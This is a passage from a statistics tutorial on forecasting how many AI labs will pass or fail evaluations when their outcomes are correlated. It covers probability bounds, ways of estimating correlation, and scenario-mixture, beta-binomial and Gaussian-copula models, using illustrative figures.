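and P(both) cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂. The correlation between Google DeepMind at 50% and Microsoft at 25% can therefore be no higher than 0.58, and between Google DeepMind and Baidu at 1% the maximum is 0.10. A forecaster who assumes ρ = 0.3 for every pair on this roster has assumed something impossible.

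### Limits on "at least k"

The limits for larger counts are easiest to derive when all n labs have the same probability p. Whenever at least k labs meet the threshold, the count is at least k. The expected count must therefore be at least k × P(S ≥ k). Since the expected count is np,

P(S ≥ k) ≤ np/k.

If ten labs each have a 20% chance of failing, the expected number of failures is two, and the probability of five or more is at most 2/5 = 40%. The probability reaches this limit if five labs chosen at random fail together 40% of the time and no lab fails otherwise. Each lab then fails with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Failures in groups smaller than five, or beyond the fifth in a larger group, would account for part of the expected two without making five or more failures any likelier.

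A similar argument gives the lower limit. The count is at most k − 1 when fewer than k labs meet the threshold, and at most n otherwise. So np ≤ (k − 1) + (n − k + 1) × P(S ≥ k), which rearranges to

P(S ≥ k) ≥ (np − k + 1)/(n − k + 1),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. For five of the ten labs it is negative, and the chance really can be zero, for example if exactly two labs always fail. For two or more failures it is 1/9, or 11%. The evaluator who always fails the last lab, and whose test has a one-in-nine chance of failing everyone, reaches this limit exactly.

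Every value between the limits is possible. If there is an even chance that the labs behave as in the 40% case and an even chance that exactly two fail, each lab still has a 20% chance of failing, and the chance of five or more failures is 20%. Changing the weights can give any figure from 0 to 40%. *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (2021) defines Boole's problem as one that fixes the chance of each event and the chance that both events in each pair occur. The chance that at least one event occurs can again take any value between its best limits.

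When the probabilities are unequal, the upper limit np/k still holds if the sum of the probabilities replaces np, but it may not be achievable. For five or more of the seventeen labs, the limit is 1.625/5 = 32.5%. Reaching it would require every evaluation to happen in a group of exactly five, but Google DeepMind has a 50% chance, which is more than 32.5%, so it must sometimes be evaluated outside such a group. The highest achievable probability comes from putting Google DeepMind in every group of five and letting the other sixteen labs fill the remaining four places. Their probabilities add up to 1.125, so the maximum is 1.125/4, or about 28%.

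The general rule, which *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* credits to Rüger (1978), repeats this step for each r from 0 to k − 1, leaving out the r highest probabilities, adding up the rest and dividing by k − r. The upper limit is the smallest result, or 100% if that is lower. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, shows how to construct joint distributions that reach this limit, and derives the lower limit by applying the same rule to the labs that do not meet the threshold. This amounts to adding up the m highest probabilities, subtracting k − 1 and dividing by m − k + 1 for each m from k to n. The lower limit is the largest result, or zero if none is positive.

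| Labs evaluated | Lowest possible | Independent | Strongest positive dependence | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 50% | 85% | 50% | 100% |
| At least 2 | 4% | 50% | 25% | 81% |
| At least 3 | 0% | 20% | 14% | 54% |
| At least 5 | 0% | 1.1% | 10% | 28% |

The figures in the last column cannot all hold in the same forecast. If five or more labs are evaluated 28% of the time, too little probability is left to guarantee at least one evaluation the rest of the time, and the chance of none is 50%. The strongest positive dependence does not give the highest chance of five or more, because it puts much of the expected count into occasions when ten or fifteen labs are evaluated. That chance is highest when no more than five labs are ever evaluated together.

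### What a known correlation leaves open

Knowing the pairwise correlation narrows these ranges but often leaves them wide. If every pair among the ten labs has zero correlation, the highest possible chance of five or more failures is 13.3%, according to a formula in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*. That is about four times the 3.3% chance under full independence. The maximum occurs when there is a 13.3% chance that exactly five labs fail, a 46.7% chance that exactly two fail and a 40% chance that exactly one fails, with every lab equally likely to be among those that fail.

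At ρ = 0.3, the chance that five or more labs fail can be anywhere from 3.2% to 39.6%. At the low end, all ten labs fail with probability 3.2%, four fail with probability 42%, and otherwise none fail. At the high end, five labs fail with probability 39.6%, one fails with probability 2%, and otherwise none fail. Both distributions have a mean of 2 and a variance of 5.92. The agency that can handle four investigations would need its emergency funds about 3% of the time in the first case and about 40% of the time in the second.

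## Estimating how strongly the outcomes are linked

The calculations so far took ρ as given, but a forecaster has to estimate it. They can base the estimate on what the labs have in common, how widely past counts varied, or how much one lab's failure would change their forecast for another. None of these gives a precise answer, so it is worth using more than one.

### A list of what links the labs

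A *shared driver* is an uncertain fact, such as the content of a law or the difficulty of a test, that raises or lowers many labs' chances together. Writing a list of shared drivers helps because it is easy to think of one and stop. The table shows an example list, with invented entries for the ten labs that face an evaluation.

| Source of dependence | Question to answer | Entry for the ten labs |
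|---|---|---|
| Law | Could one rule change the outcome for many labs? | A bill before parliament would raise the pass mark for all ten |
| Evaluator | Do the labs take the same test, with the same scorers? | One test for all ten, with a 25% chance that it is hard |
| Supplier | Do several labs depend on one company? | Six labs buy the same safety filter |
| Training method | Do the labs use a technique that may have a common flaw? | Eight labs teach their models to refuse harmful requests in the same way |
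| Base model | Do any labs build on the same underlying model? | Labs C, D and E license one model |
| Imitation | Would one lab's action change what others do? | If one lab postpones its test to make repairs, others may follow |
| Scarce resource | Can only some of the labs get what they need? | The one specialist repair firm has time for three labs |

Most of these factors make the labs more likely to pass or fail together. The scarce resource has the opposite effect, because when one lab gets the repair firm's time, less is left for the others.

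A shared driver belongs on the list only while it is uncertain. A law that is already in force and has a clear meaning affects the individual probabilities but does not raise ρ.

The forecaster can then work out roughly how much each driver matters. Suppose a driver is present with probability w and raises every lab's chance of failing by d. If the labs are otherwise independent, the formula for a shared unknown chance becomes

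ρ = w(1 − w)d² / [p(1 − p)].

A hard test raises each lab's chance from 10% to 50%, so the test contributes 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.4² / 0.16 = 0.19. If the bill has an even chance of passing and would raise each lab's chance from 15% to 25%, it contributes only 0.016 on its own. Because the formula squares d, the change in each lab's chance, a forecaster can usually ignore drivers that would move that chance by only a few points.

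Some causes of correlation affect only some of the labs. If all the labs have the same probability of meeting the threshold, the variance of the count depends on the average correlation over all pairs. Labs C, D and E share a base model, but they make up only three of the 45 pairs. Even if those three labs always pass or fail together, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.19 because of the test, the average is only 0.24.

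Labs' outcomes may also be correlated because the labs are similar. Wang, Leng and Tang (2025), in *Generalized Correlation Regression for Disentangling Dependence in Clustered Data*, studied whether mothers in Guatemala received modern care before each of 2,223 births. Care was correlated across births to the same mother, births in the same community, and births to different mothers with similar backgrounds. Outcomes for labs of similar size, or under the same government, could be correlated in this last way even if the labs share no supplier or model.

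Imitation needs separate treatment because it changes each lab's probability as well as the correlation. Suppose each of two labs has a 15% chance of signing a code unprompted, and if only one does, the other copies it a third of the time. Each lab's chance of signing is then about 19%, and the correlation is 0.45. A forecaster who considered each lab in isolation would estimate 15% and zero.

Past counts alone may not show whether labs imitated one another. Crawford and Zelterman (2013), in *Markov counting models for correlated binary responses*, model disease in a household by giving each healthy member a constant risk from outside, plus an extra risk for every member who is already ill. If the extra risk is zero, the outcomes are independent. But they note that a positive estimate might indicate a genetic or household component, so it doesn't prove contagion. Similarly, if past codes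 were each signed by either many labs or hardly any, that doesn't prove the labs imitated one another.

### Estimating ρ from past rounds

If the same labs have faced a similar test several times, the spread of the counts gives an estimate of ρ. Rearranging the variance formula gives

ρ = [Var(S)/(np(1 − p)) − 1] / (n − 1).

Suppose that the ten labs took a test in each of the last six years, and that 1, 0, 5, 2, 0 and 4 of them failed. The mean is 2, so p is 20%. The squared distances from the mean add up to 22, and dividing by 5, one less than the number of rounds, gives a variance of 4.4. Independent labs would have a variance of 1.6, so the estimate is (4.4/1.6 − 1)/9 = 0.19. (Dividing by 6 would give 0.14, which is too low on average because the mean comes from the same six numbers.)

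Under the usual chi-squared approximation, if the labs were independent, six rounds would give an estimate between about −0.09 and 0.13 nine times out of ten. An estimate of 0.19 or more would occur only about 2% of the time, so the series is decent evidence of some positive correlation.

Six rounds of results give only weak evidence of how strong the correlation is. Suppose the true correlation, ρ, is 0.19 because each year's test has a 25% chance of being hard. Even if the forecaster knows that p is 20%, an estimate of ρ from six rounds has a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) of about 0.20, which is as large as ρ. The standard error is 0.23 with five rounds and still 0.11 with twenty.

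There is also an 18% chance that all six tests were easy. The forecaster would then see about one failure a year, put p near 10% and ρ near zero, and have no warning of how many labs might fail a hard test. A single bad year can instead raise the estimate of ρ sharply. If eight labs fail in the seventh round of the invented series, the estimate nearly doubles to 0.37, whereas if two fail it drops to 0.14.

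The formula also assumes that all labs have the same probability. If five labs each fail 40% of the time and the other five never fail, np(1 − p) is 1.6, but the number of failures has a variance of only 1.2 when outcomes are independent. The formula then gives a correlation of −0.03 on average when the true correlation is zero. Replacing np(1 − p) with the sum of the labs' separate variances corrects this.

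A trend can cause a much larger error. If the same six counts came in the order 5, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, the estimate would still be 0.19, because the formula does not use the order of the rounds. But this order suggests that the labs are getting better at the test. A straight line fits every count to within one failure, and the variance left around the line is about 0.3, less than independent labs would normally produce. The apparent correlation comes from assuming that p was 20% throughout when it was falling. A forecaster who allows for the trend would expect almost no failures next year, instead of two with a wide spread.

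This will often be a problem with AI, since both the models and the tests change from year to year. The trend becomes a source of correlation again if nobody knows whether it will continue. For example, the evaluator may introduce a harder test next year that undoes the labs' progress. Such a change would affect all the labs, and the forecaster has to judge separately how much correlation this possibility adds, because the past counts contain no example of it.

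### Asking what one failure would imply

Many AI counts have no earlier rounds, which leaves judgement. A forecaster can ask themselves a simple question: suppose I learn that lab A has failed, and learn nothing else. What is the chance that lab B fails? If both labs had the same probability p beforehand, then

ρ = [P(B fails | A fails) − p] / (1 − p).

A rise from 20% to 44% gives 0.24/0.8 = 0.3. The words "nothing else" matter because the reason for A's result affects how much B's chance should change. Learning that A failed because of a clerical error should barely change it, while learning that A failed on a section every lab finds difficult should change it a lot.

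The forecaster should also answer the question for the case where A passes. The two answers, weighted by the chance of each case, must average to the original 20%, so an answer of 44% if A fails requires 14% if A passes. Answers of 44% and 20% would imply an overall probability of nearly 25%, and the forecaster would need to revise one of them or the original 20%.

An error in the conditional probability changes ρ more when p is high. An error of 8 points changes ρ by 0.1 when p is 20%, but by 0.4 when p is 80%. Two labs' passes have the same correlation as their failures, so it is better to estimate the conditional probability for whichever outcome is less likely.

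People who find these numbers hard to produce can start from words. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, describe a scale that analysts of human error use to judge how far a failure at one task makes failure at another more likely. Each verbal level has a number K, and for two tasks with equal probabilities the scale's formula amounts to ρ = 1/(K + 1). Applied to two labs at 20%, it gives these values:

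| Dependence | K | ρ | Chance that B fails if A has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | ∞ | 0 | 20% |
| Low | 19 | 0.05 | 24% |
| Medium | 6 | 0.14 | 31% |
| High | 1 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Complete | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The levels are a convention that was not designed for AI labs. Forecasters can still use them to check their wording, because someone who calls the dependence "medium" may have in mind a conditional probability well above 31%.

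### How well people judge dependence

Most experiments on this have used quantities such as share returns or people's heights and weights, for which researchers can calculate the true correlation. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, asked 58 business students about three pairs of monthly financial returns. The students judged each pair in three ways:

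- They stated the correlation directly.
- They gave the probability that two observations would rank the same way on both measures (for height and weight, that the lighter of two men is also the shorter).
- They estimated the percentile of one return after learning the percentile of the other.

After conversion to correlations, the students' answers were wrong by about 0.25 on average, whichever method they used. On average they ranked the three pairs correctly, but they underestimated the strong relationships. The S&P 500 and the Dow Jones index had a correlation of 0.95, while the average answers ranged from 0.77 to 0.81. If forecasters make the same mistake about labs, they will underestimate dependence most where it is strongest, for example between labs that license the same model.

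An error of 0.25 in ρ makes a large difference to the spread of the count. With ρ at 0.3, the standard deviation for the ten labs is 2.4, but it is 1.5 if ρ is really 0.05 and 3.1 if ρ is really 0.55.

A larger comparison, *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000), tested six methods in two experiments and found that asking people directly for the correlation was the most accurate. People also found this easier than the other methods, and their answers varied less. Asking for a conditional probability came fourth for accuracy and was among the worst for consistency, according to Werner and colleagues, and asking for the probability that both events happen came last.

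That last result is unsurprising, since people tend to overestimate the chance that several things all happen. If two labs each have a 20% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 4% if their outcomes are independent. Someone who estimates 8% has implied a correlation of 0.25, perhaps without meaning to imply any.

The case for the direct question is less clear for labs. To turn a conditional probability about share returns into a correlation, researchers must assume a shape for the joint distribution, and some of the measured error may come from that assumption. Yes/no outcomes don't need this assumption because the conversion is exact. A correlation of 0.3 between two failures is also hard to picture until it is restated as one failure raising the chance of the other from 20% to 44%. Even for continuous quantities, the evidence is mixed. Werner and colleagues report a study of 14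 experts on air pollution in Alabama in which direct estimates did better on one comparison and conditional probabilities did better on another.

Their review also names two biases that can affect conditional judgements. *Illusory correlation* is a belief in a link that the evidence doesn't support, which arises because some examples come to mind more easily than others. A year in which five labs failed together is easier to remember than the years in which one or none did. *Confusion of the inverse* means mixing up the chance of B given A with the chance of A given B. The two are equal if both labs are equally likely to meet the threshold, but can be very different otherwise.

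One remedy is to write out the probabilities that an answer implies for all four combinations of outcomes. Suppose labs A and B each have a 20% chance of failing, and a forecaster says B has a 44% chance of failing if A fails. Then the chance that both fail is 8.8%, that only A fails is 11.2%, that only B fails is 11.2%, and that neither fails is 68.8%. In a 1983 study that Werner and colleagues cite, this kind of table greatly improved people's conditional judgements.

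Clemen and colleagues found that one person can improve an estimate by averaging the results of several methods. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) found that adding people generally helps much more than adding methods, and that averaging only those who judge correlations well helps most. Forecasters with a good record on single labs may not be the right ones to choose. In a rainfall study that Werner and colleagues describe, the experts who judged individual quantities best were not the ones who judged dependence best.

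Averaging forecasters' estimates of ρ can miss one source of correlation. If two forecasters both think the labs' outcomes are independent, their average ρ is zero. But if they disagree about each lab's chance of failing, someone who trusts them equally doesn't know which of them is right, and that uncertainty makes the outcomes correlated in that person's forecast, just as uncertainty about one's own judgement does.

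### The values that ρ can take

Yes/no outcomes limit the possible correlations far more than continuous quantities do. If lab A has a 50% chance of failing and lab B a 5% chance, their correlation can be no higher than 0.23, by the same calculation as for Google DeepMind and Microsoft. At that maximum, A always fails when B does, while B fails only 10% of the time when A does. A correlation of 0.2 sounds modest, but for this pair it is close to the strongest dependence possible. On a roster with very unequal probabilities, it is therefore safer to work with conditional probabilities than to choose a single ρ for every pair. The conversion for two unequal labs is

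ρ = [P(B fails | A fails) − p_B] × √(p_A / [(1 − p_A)p_B(1 − p_B)]).

Correlations between labs' outcomes can't go as far below zero as above it. Two labs that each have a 20% chance of failing, and never fail together, have a correlation of −0.25, but ten such labs can't all have that correlation with one another. Kadane's lower limit for a correlation shared by all pairs is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.11 for ten labs. At that limit, exactly one of the other nine labs fails whenever lab A does, so lab B's chance of failing is then 11%. It is therefore impossible for competition to cut B's chance to 5% after A fails if the same holds for every pair.

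The limit is slightly higher when the expected count is not a whole number. With ten labs at 25%, the expected count is 2.5, so the count must vary at least between 2 and 3, and ρ can't be below −0.096. Some standard formulas allow even less negative correlation. Crawford and Zelterman give a lower limit on ρ for the beta-binomial, a common count distribution that takes ρ as an input. For ten labs at 20%, that limit is only −0.02.

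Forecasters who assess each pair separately can also contradict themselves. If A nearly always fails when B does, and B nearly always fails when C does, A and C cannot be independent (assuming equal probabilities). Such contradictions are easy to miss among 45 pairs, which is a good reason to assess a few shared drivers and calculate the correlations from them.

### When the data are thin

When there are few or no past rounds, the simplest approach is to make the whole forecast with a low, a middle and a high value of ρ, such as 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4, and see whether the decision changes. For the ten labs, these values would give standard deviations of 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7.

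Clemen and Reilly did something similar for an invented airline that was deciding whether to buy an aircraft. They raised or lowered each of four correlations by 0.25 or left it unchanged, which gave 81 combinations, five of them mathematically impossible. In half of the remaining cases, the standard deviation of the profit stayed within 13% of its original value. Counts of labs are more sensitive to errors in correlation, because an error in a common ρ affects every pair in the same direction. Using a range of values for ρ shows this sensitivity, but it produces several forecasts when only one is needed.

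A prior on ρ solves that problem by giving each possible value a weight and averaging the resulting forecasts. It also provides a sensible way to use a short record. Suppose the forecaster expects ρ to be about 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and then gets an estimate from six rounds with a standard error of 0.2. The usual rule weights each figure by the inverse of its squared error, which gives the estimate a fifth of the weight. Even an estimate of 0.5 would then move the forecaster only to 0.26. But the prior is hard to justify. It works best when there are records from comparable tests or codes, and otherwise it may be little more than a guess.

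A forecaster can use named scenarios instead of guessing ρ. The forecaster gives a probability to each state of a shared driver, such as a hard or an easy test, and then estimates each lab's chance of failing in each state. These figures determine the correlation, which is always compatible with the labs' individual probabilities, even when those are very different.

Some experimental evidence supports asking about causes in this way. Werner and colleagues describe a study in which people used a simulation to learn how three causes affected whether a fictional rock showed anti-gravity, then judged the chance of the effect. Their judgements were least accurate when they estimated the probabilities for combinations of causes directly, and most accurate with a method in which they answered questions about one cause at a time.

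Scenarios also make it easier to update the forecast after news. If the evaluator publishes sample questions and the chance of a hard test falls from 25% to 10%, each lab's chance of failing drops to 14% and ρ drops from 0.19 to 0.12. A forecaster who had chosen ρ without using scenarios would not know how to change it.

Their main weakness is that people leave things out. Werner and colleagues cite engineers' risk models, where the possible common causes of failure are too varied to model one by one but have a large effect together. If the forecaster lists only the test's difficulty and then treats the labs as independent, the forecast omits the possibility of a flaw in a shared training method.

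For most AI counts, scenarios are still the best starting point, because the records are short and a shared driver is easier to discuss than a correlation. The forecaster can then allow for drivers the scenarios leave out by trying a small range of extra correlation within each one. A prior becomes a better option as comparable rounds accumulate.

A forecaster can use the conditional question to check the scenarios. The hard-test and easy-test scenarios imply that B has a 35% chance of failing if A has failed. A forecaster who answers 44% to the conditional question either has another shared driver in mind or thinks the test's difficulty matters more than the scenarios allow. Changing the failure rates to 58% on the hard test and 7% on the easy one would make the scenarios imply 44% too.

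## Building the joint distribution

If a forecaster gives each of ten labs a 20% chance of meeting the threshold and sets ρ = 0.3 for each pair, the count has a mean of 2 and a variance of 5.9. To give a probability for every count from 0 to 10, the forecaster must also assume how the outcomes are linked. The scenario mixture, the beta-binomial and the latent-factor model cover most cases. In all three, the labs share an unknown chance of meeting the threshold, and their outcomes are independent given that chance. The constructions differ in which values the shared chance can take and how likely each value is.

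### A short list of scenarios

A *scenario mixture* takes four steps:

1. List the scenarios and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Give every lab a chance of failing in each scenario. The weighted average must equal the lab's individual probability.
3. Work out the distribution of the count within each scenario as if the labs were independent, with the binomial formula if their chances are equal and the recursion if they are not.
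4. Average the distributions, using the weights.

With weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and a distribution P₁, P₂ and so on for each scenario,

P(S = k) = w₁P₁(k) + w₂P₂(k) + …

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the test exposes a weakness common to current training methods, in which case each of the ten labs fails with probability 64%. Otherwise each fails with probability 9%. The average failure probability is 0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 9% = 20%, and ρ is 0.30. The chance that no lab fails is 0.8 × 0.91¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.36¹⁰ = 31%. The chance that five or more fail is 18%, nearly all of it from the shared-weakness scenario. The distribution has a second peak at seven failures (4.9%), with a dip at four (2.2%).

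A forecaster who already has p and ρ, and has chosen a weight w for the bad scenario, can find the two chances from

high = p + √[ρp(1 − p)(1 − w)/w] and low = p − √[ρp(1 − p)w/(1 − w)].

Neither may fall outside the range from 0 to 1, which for the ten labs means that w must lie between 7% and 45%.

### A smooth range of chances

Sometimes a forecaster has no particular scenarios in mind and only thinks that the shared chance could be anywhere from near zero to well over a half. The *beta-binomial* draws the shared chance from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The curve's average is a/(a + b), and Hisakado and colleagues give the correlation between two outcomes as 1/(a + b + 1). Turning these around,

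a + b = (1 − ρ)/ρ, a = p(a + b) and b = (1 − p)(a + b).

For the ten labs, a + b is 2.33, so a is 0.467 and b is 1.867. The probability of k failures among n labs is then

P(S = k) = C(n, k) × [a(a + 1)…(a + k − 1)] × [b(b + 1)…(b + n − k − 1)] / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)…(a + b + n − 1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k labs from n, and a bracket with no terms equals 1.

The two parameters, a = 0.467 and b = 1.867, act like counts of earlier failures and passes, to which the forecaster adds each new result. After i failures and j passes, the next lab's chance of failing is (a + i)/(a + b + i + j). The first lab therefore passes with probability 80%, the second with probability 86% if the first passed, and the third with probability 89% if both did. Multiplying the ten labs' pass probabilities, each calculated as if all earlier labs had passed, gives a 40% chance that no lab fails.

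The same rule updates a forecast as results arrive. If three labs report first and all pass, the fourth lab's chance of failing drops from 20% to 9%. If one of the three fails, that chance rises to 27.5%. Either way, the correlation among the remaining labs falls from 0.3 to 0.16, because the first results remove some uncertainty about the shared chance.

### A hidden score for each lab

A *latent-factor model* gives lab i a hidden score for how much trouble it has with the test:

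Xᵢ = √r × Z + √(1 − r) × εᵢ.

Z is the driver that all labs share, and εᵢ is luck specific to lab i. Z and each εᵢ are separate draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A lab fails if its score is above a cut-off c, chosen so that a standard normal draw exceeds it with probability p. If p is 20%, c is 0.842. The number r is the correlation between two labs' hidden scores.

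The model comes from banking. *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (Vasicek, 2002) applies it to loans. The score is the value of a borrower's assets, Z is something like an economic index, and the borrower defaults if the assets fall too low. *On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000) reaches the same structure through *copulas*, functions that join separate distributions into a joint one, so the model is also called the one-factor Gaussian copula.

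If Z takes the value z, the labs are independent and each fails with probability

p(z) = Φ[(√r × z − c)/√(1 − r)],

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw is below x. The forecaster then averages over z. *Modeling portfolio loss distribution under infectious defaults and immunization* (2025) replaces the continuous range of z with a list of separate values, and this works well for labs too: the 2025 paper's method turns the problem into a scenario mixture. For the ten labs it is enough to take the 21 values from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.5, weight each by the height of the bell curve there, and scale the weights to add up to 1. With r at 0.51, each lab's chance of failing is 1% if z is −1, 12% if z is 0, 43% if z is 1 and 80% if z is 2. *Temporal Coarse-Graining of Latent Default-Probability Paths Generates Effective Default Correlation* (2026) accordingly describes the model as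 a continuous mixture of binomials.

The hidden correlation r is easily confused with ρ, the correlation between the yes/no outcomes, which is smaller. For labs with a 20% chance of failing, an r of 0.51 produces a ρ of only 0.30. The gap is proportionally wider for rarer events. A table in *Statistical Moments, Risk Weighting and Percentiles of a Loss Distribution* (van der Burgt, 2026) gives a 0.094% probability that two borrowers both default when each has a 2% chance of default and their hidden correlation is 0.164, which makes ρ just 0.027. A forecaster who has estimated ρ should find r by raising it until the average of p(z)² equals the chance that two given labs both fail. For the ten labs, that chance is 8.8%.

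The relation between the hidden correlation and the correlation between outcomes also changes with the deadline. In an example by Li, two companies have a hidden correlation of 0.1, and the correlation between their defaults is about 0.02 over six months but 0.03 to 0.04 over twelve. A ρ estimated from yearly records is therefore too high for a six-month question of this kind, even if the labs have not changed.

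### The ten labs under each construction

All three dependent columns below have a mean of 2 and ρ = 0.3.

| Labs that fail | Independent | Scenario mixture | Beta-binomial | Latent factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 31.2% | 39.9% | 38.9% |
| One | 26.8% | 30.8% | 17.1% | 18.3% |
| Two | 30.2% | 13.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Three or four | 28.9% | 6.3% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| Five or more | 3.3% | 17.9% | 16.5% | 16.1% |
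| Eight or more | 0.01% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| All ten | 1 in 10 million | 0.23% | 0.73% | 0.89% |

All three constructions give the agency a 16% to 18% chance of needing emergency funds for a fifth investigation, so the choice among them hardly matters to it. The important step was dropping the assumption of independence. The choice does matter to the ministry that needs at least one lab to pass, because its estimate varies almost fourfold across the three.

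This happens because ρ determines only how one lab's failure changes the chance that another fails. In every dependent column, lab B's chance of failing is 44% if lab A has failed, but the chances after longer runs of failures differ. If nine labs have failed, the tenth has a 64% chance of failing in the mixture, because the forecaster can conclude at worst that the bad scenario holds. The figure is 84% for the beta-binomial and 86% for the latent-factor model, where each further failure raises the estimate of the shared chance. In the mixture, a lab's chance of failing never falls below 9%, so there is a 61% chance of at least one failure even in the good scenario. The other two models allow chances close to zero, which makes a count of zero more likely.

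Two-scenario mixtures can differ even more from one another. All rows of the next table have the same mean and a ρ of 0.3.

| Weight on the bad scenario | Each lab's chance (good, bad) | None fail | Five or more | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 14%, 100% | 21% | 8% | 7% |
| 20% | 9%, 64% | 31% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 45% | 0%, 44% | 55% | 21% | 0.01% |

The first row could describe a scoring fault that fails every lab, and the last row could describe a test that no lab can fail unless the evaluator adds a new section. Hisakado and colleagues call the first row's model "binomial plus". They also compared models of 30 units with p at 50% and ρ at 0.3. The two-scenario distribution had two separate peaks, while the beta-binomial was broad and flat. A forecaster whose decision depends on the probability of zero or all ten should ask whether any single event would fail every lab, and how likely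 that event is.

### When each failure is rare

The latent-factor model has a weakness with rare events. If r stays at 0.51 and each lab's chance of failing drops from 20% to 1%, lab B's chance of failing, given that A has failed, drops from 44% to 13%. With a normal copula, this conditional chance falls towards zero as the individual chance shrinks, at any hidden correlation below 1. Statisticians call its limit *tail dependence*.

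In the latent-factor model, an extreme score needs an extreme value of the shared factor Z, extreme luck specific to that lab, or some of both. The model has no separate mechanism for one event that hits every lab. Another copula on Li's list does, because it mixes independence with complete dependence. The labs all have the same outcome with probability 0.3, say, and are independent otherwise. If each lab fails with probability p, lab B's chance of failing after A has failed is 0.3 + 0.7p, which never goes below 30% however rare failure becomes. The difference between the models is large even when each lab has a 20% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is then 6% with this copula, compared with 0.9% in the latent-factor model.

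Whether a normal copula is realistic depends on what causes the rare failures. Suppose each of ten labs has a 1% chance of a serious security breach. If breaches come from separate mistakes under a common level of pressure, the normal copula may be adequate. But if half of that 1% comes from a flaw in shared software that would cause a breach at all ten labs, then when lab A is breached, lab B has at least a 50% chance of being breached too. In that case, the forecaster should model the flaw as a separate scenario.

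### Unequal labs

The latent-factor model handles unequal probabilities by giving each lab its own cut-off, cᵢ. *Regulatory Capital Modelling for Credit Risk* (2014) derives the general formula. The forecaster computes each lab's chance of meeting the threshold at each value of z, runs the recursion on those chances, and averages the results.

The seventeen labs in the Metaculus group have individual probabilities ranging from 1% to 50%. A hidden correlation of 0.5 leaves the expected count at 1.625 but raises the chance that no lab has its models evaluated from 15% under independence to 38%. The chance of five or more rises from 1.1% to 9.5%, and the standard deviation of the count doubles from 1.1 to 2.2.

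A single hidden correlation r produces a different ρ for each pair of labs, such as 0.30 for Google DeepMind and Microsoft but only 0.09 for Google DeepMind and Baidu. The labs' individual probabilities limit these values to 0.58 and 0.10 respectively, and ρ stays within such limits for any r between 0 and 1. When labs have different probabilities, this makes the model much safer than choosing a single ρ, which can exceed the limit for some pairs. The beta-binomial cannot be extended this way because it treats every lab alike.

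### Separate factors for separate groups

Some shared drivers reach only part of the roster. A US law may change the outcome for American labs and leave Chinese ones alone, while a shortage of chips may affect both. The score then gets a second shared part:

Xᵢ = √g × G + √h × H + √(1 − g − h) × εᵢ.

All labs share G. The American labs share one value of H, and the Chinese labs share another, drawn separately. The hidden correlation between two labs is g + h if they are in the same group and g if they are not.

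To compute the distribution of the count, the forecaster first fixes a value of G. Each group is then an ordinary latent-factor problem with its own H, so the forecaster can find the two groups' distributions separately. The chance of k failures in total is the sum, over every j, of the chance of j failures in the first group times the chance of k − j in the second. Finally, the forecaster averages these totals over G.

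Suppose five of the ten labs are American and five Chinese, labs in the same group have a hidden correlation of 0.51, and the two groups are independent. The chance that no lab fails is then 27%, compared with 39% when a single factor drives all ten. The chance of five or more failures drops from 16% to 11%, and the chance that all ten fail drops from 0.9% to 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,600. A forecaster who applies the correlation between American labs to the whole world will therefore overstate the chance of extreme counts. Full independence between the groups is also a strong assumption, since labs in both countries read the same research, and even a small correlation between the groups raises the chance that all ten fail.

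### Counts that are narrower than independence allows

When labs compete for something scarce, their outcomes can be negatively correlated. A model in which all labs share the same unknown chance of meeting the threshold cannot produce a negative correlation, and the beta-binomial formula allows correlations only down to −0.02 for the ten labs.

The *Conway-Maxwell-binomial*, which Kadane recommends for such cases, goes further. It raises the binomial's counting term to a power ν:

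P(S = k) is proportional to C(n, k)^ν × π^k × (1 − π)^(n − k).

When ν = 1, this distribution is the ordinary binomial. Larger values of ν give negative association, and smaller values give positive association. With ν = 2 and a mean of two failures among the ten labs, the chance that none fails is 3.6%, the chance that five or more fail is 0.6%, and ρ is −0.05. The parameter π is no longer each lab's probability of failing. Here π has to be 7% to give each lab a 20% chance, and the forecaster has to find that value by trial and error.

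When Kadane fitted the soybean seedling data, the Conway-Maxwell binomial had a total squared error of 3.77, compared with 8.96 for the ordinary binomial. A rival model, which mixed independent outcomes with outcomes that are all the same, had an error of 4.16. Data from only 20 pots can't show which of these two alternatives is the better model. Kadane and a co-author also studied killings in medieval Norway, where a killer received five official letters. He probably stored them together, so they expected the letters to survive or perish together. If anything, the data suggested the opposite, and they settled on the ordinary binomial. Outcomes with a plausible shared cause may therefore show no detectable positive correlation in the counts.

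The Conway-Maxwell-binomial distribution describes how many labs meet the threshold but not which ones fail. If the forecaster knows the cause of the scarcity, such as a repair firm with time for only three labs, it is clearer to simulate the labs competing for the firm's three places.

### What happened to these models in banking

The field of credit risk has used these models most. According to van der Burgt, international bank regulators adopted Vasicek's formula in 2006 for setting capital requirements. Under this formula, a shared factor can make extreme losses much larger. In a large portfolio where each loan has a 1% chance of default and the hidden correlation is 0.4, nearly a third of the loans default in the worst year in a thousand. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put the figure below 10%.

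Vasicek also compared the formula with a simulation of an actual bank's 479 loans that used fourteen shared factors, and found a reasonably good fit in the tail. That supports replacing many factors with one. It is weaker evidence that the factors were right, because he compared the formula with another model rather than with actual defaults.

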